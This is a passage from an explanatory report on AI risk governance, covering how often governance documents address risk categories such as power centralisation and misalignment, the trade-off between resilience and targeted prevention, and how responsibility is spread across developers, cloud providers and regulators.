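| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Inequality and unemployment appear in 36 documents, 7 of which cover them well, while the security of AI systems appears in 332, 73 of which cover it well. Many documents mention competitive dynamics, but only 16% of those describe specific measures.

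A low count doesn't prove that a risk is ungoverned, because the archive mostly leaves out general laws, including much of the competition, labour and constitutional law that limits private and public power. The archive also includes bills that never passed, so a high count doesn't prove that a risk is under control. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which was still validating the ratings in 2026, warns that the language model tends to find coverage where a document only uses the vocabulary of governance.

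The counts are most useful for deciding where to look next. For example, someone who notices that only one document covers power centralisation well could check whether any existing law specifies whose orders a military AI system must follow. If none does, that is a real gap, and it may be easy to close.

But closing a gap takes time. Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

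### Resilience or specific prevention

Some work reduces the harm from many risks at once, including risks that nobody has listed. Examples include offline backups, spare hospital capacity and staff who can work without AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

A calculation supports general measures. Suppose a specific measure halves one risk, and a general measure at the same cost lowers every risk by a tenth. The specific measure prevents more harm only if the risk it targets makes up more than a fifth of the total expected loss. If every catastrophe is equally bad, no risk in the expert survey makes up even a tenth of the total.

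But some catastrophes are worse than others. A risk of extinction could outweigh all the other risks combined, and spare hospital beds would be little help against it. Resilience means being able to recover, so it is weakest against harms that prevent recovery, such as a permanent dictatorship. A measure that lowers every risk by a tenth may also be far more expensive than one that halves a single risk.

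The choice also depends on how quickly AI's effects arrive. Kapoor and colleagues expect that speed to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability, which would give institutions time to adapt. If AI research keeps accelerating, some dangers may arrive before slow improvements in resilience are in place. The case for prevention is then strongest for fast, irreversible harms, and the case for resilience for familiar harms that could arise in many ways.

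### Where a catalogue misleads

A catalogue can only rank the risks it lists. A new danger is missing from the MIT repository, for example, until someone writes about it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends leaving an ample margin for dangers that nobody can foresee. A funder could do this by keeping part of its budget unassigned and spending it when incidents reveal something unexpected.

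Numbers can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. In the worked example, the inspectors score 1.50 and the independent checks 1.40. A slightly different guess about costs would reverse the order, so differences that small shouldn't decide where money goes.

Risk categories can lead people to focus on one responsible party. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and relatively little to the companies that supply computing power and data. Yet one panellist pointed out that many developers switch on their cloud provider's tool for detecting bias and trust it to work. If the tool is poor, a regulator who thinks of discrimination as the developer's problem may never examine the cloud provider, which could fix the tool for thousands of customers.

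When many parties share responsibility, each may assume that another will act. The EU's code addresses this problem within a company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign people to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor their management, and provide assurance. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. The code doesn't assign such roles across the developers, cloud companies, hospitals and ministries along a pathway. A catalogue would be more useful if it listed, beside each risk, the barrier that each of these organisations controls.
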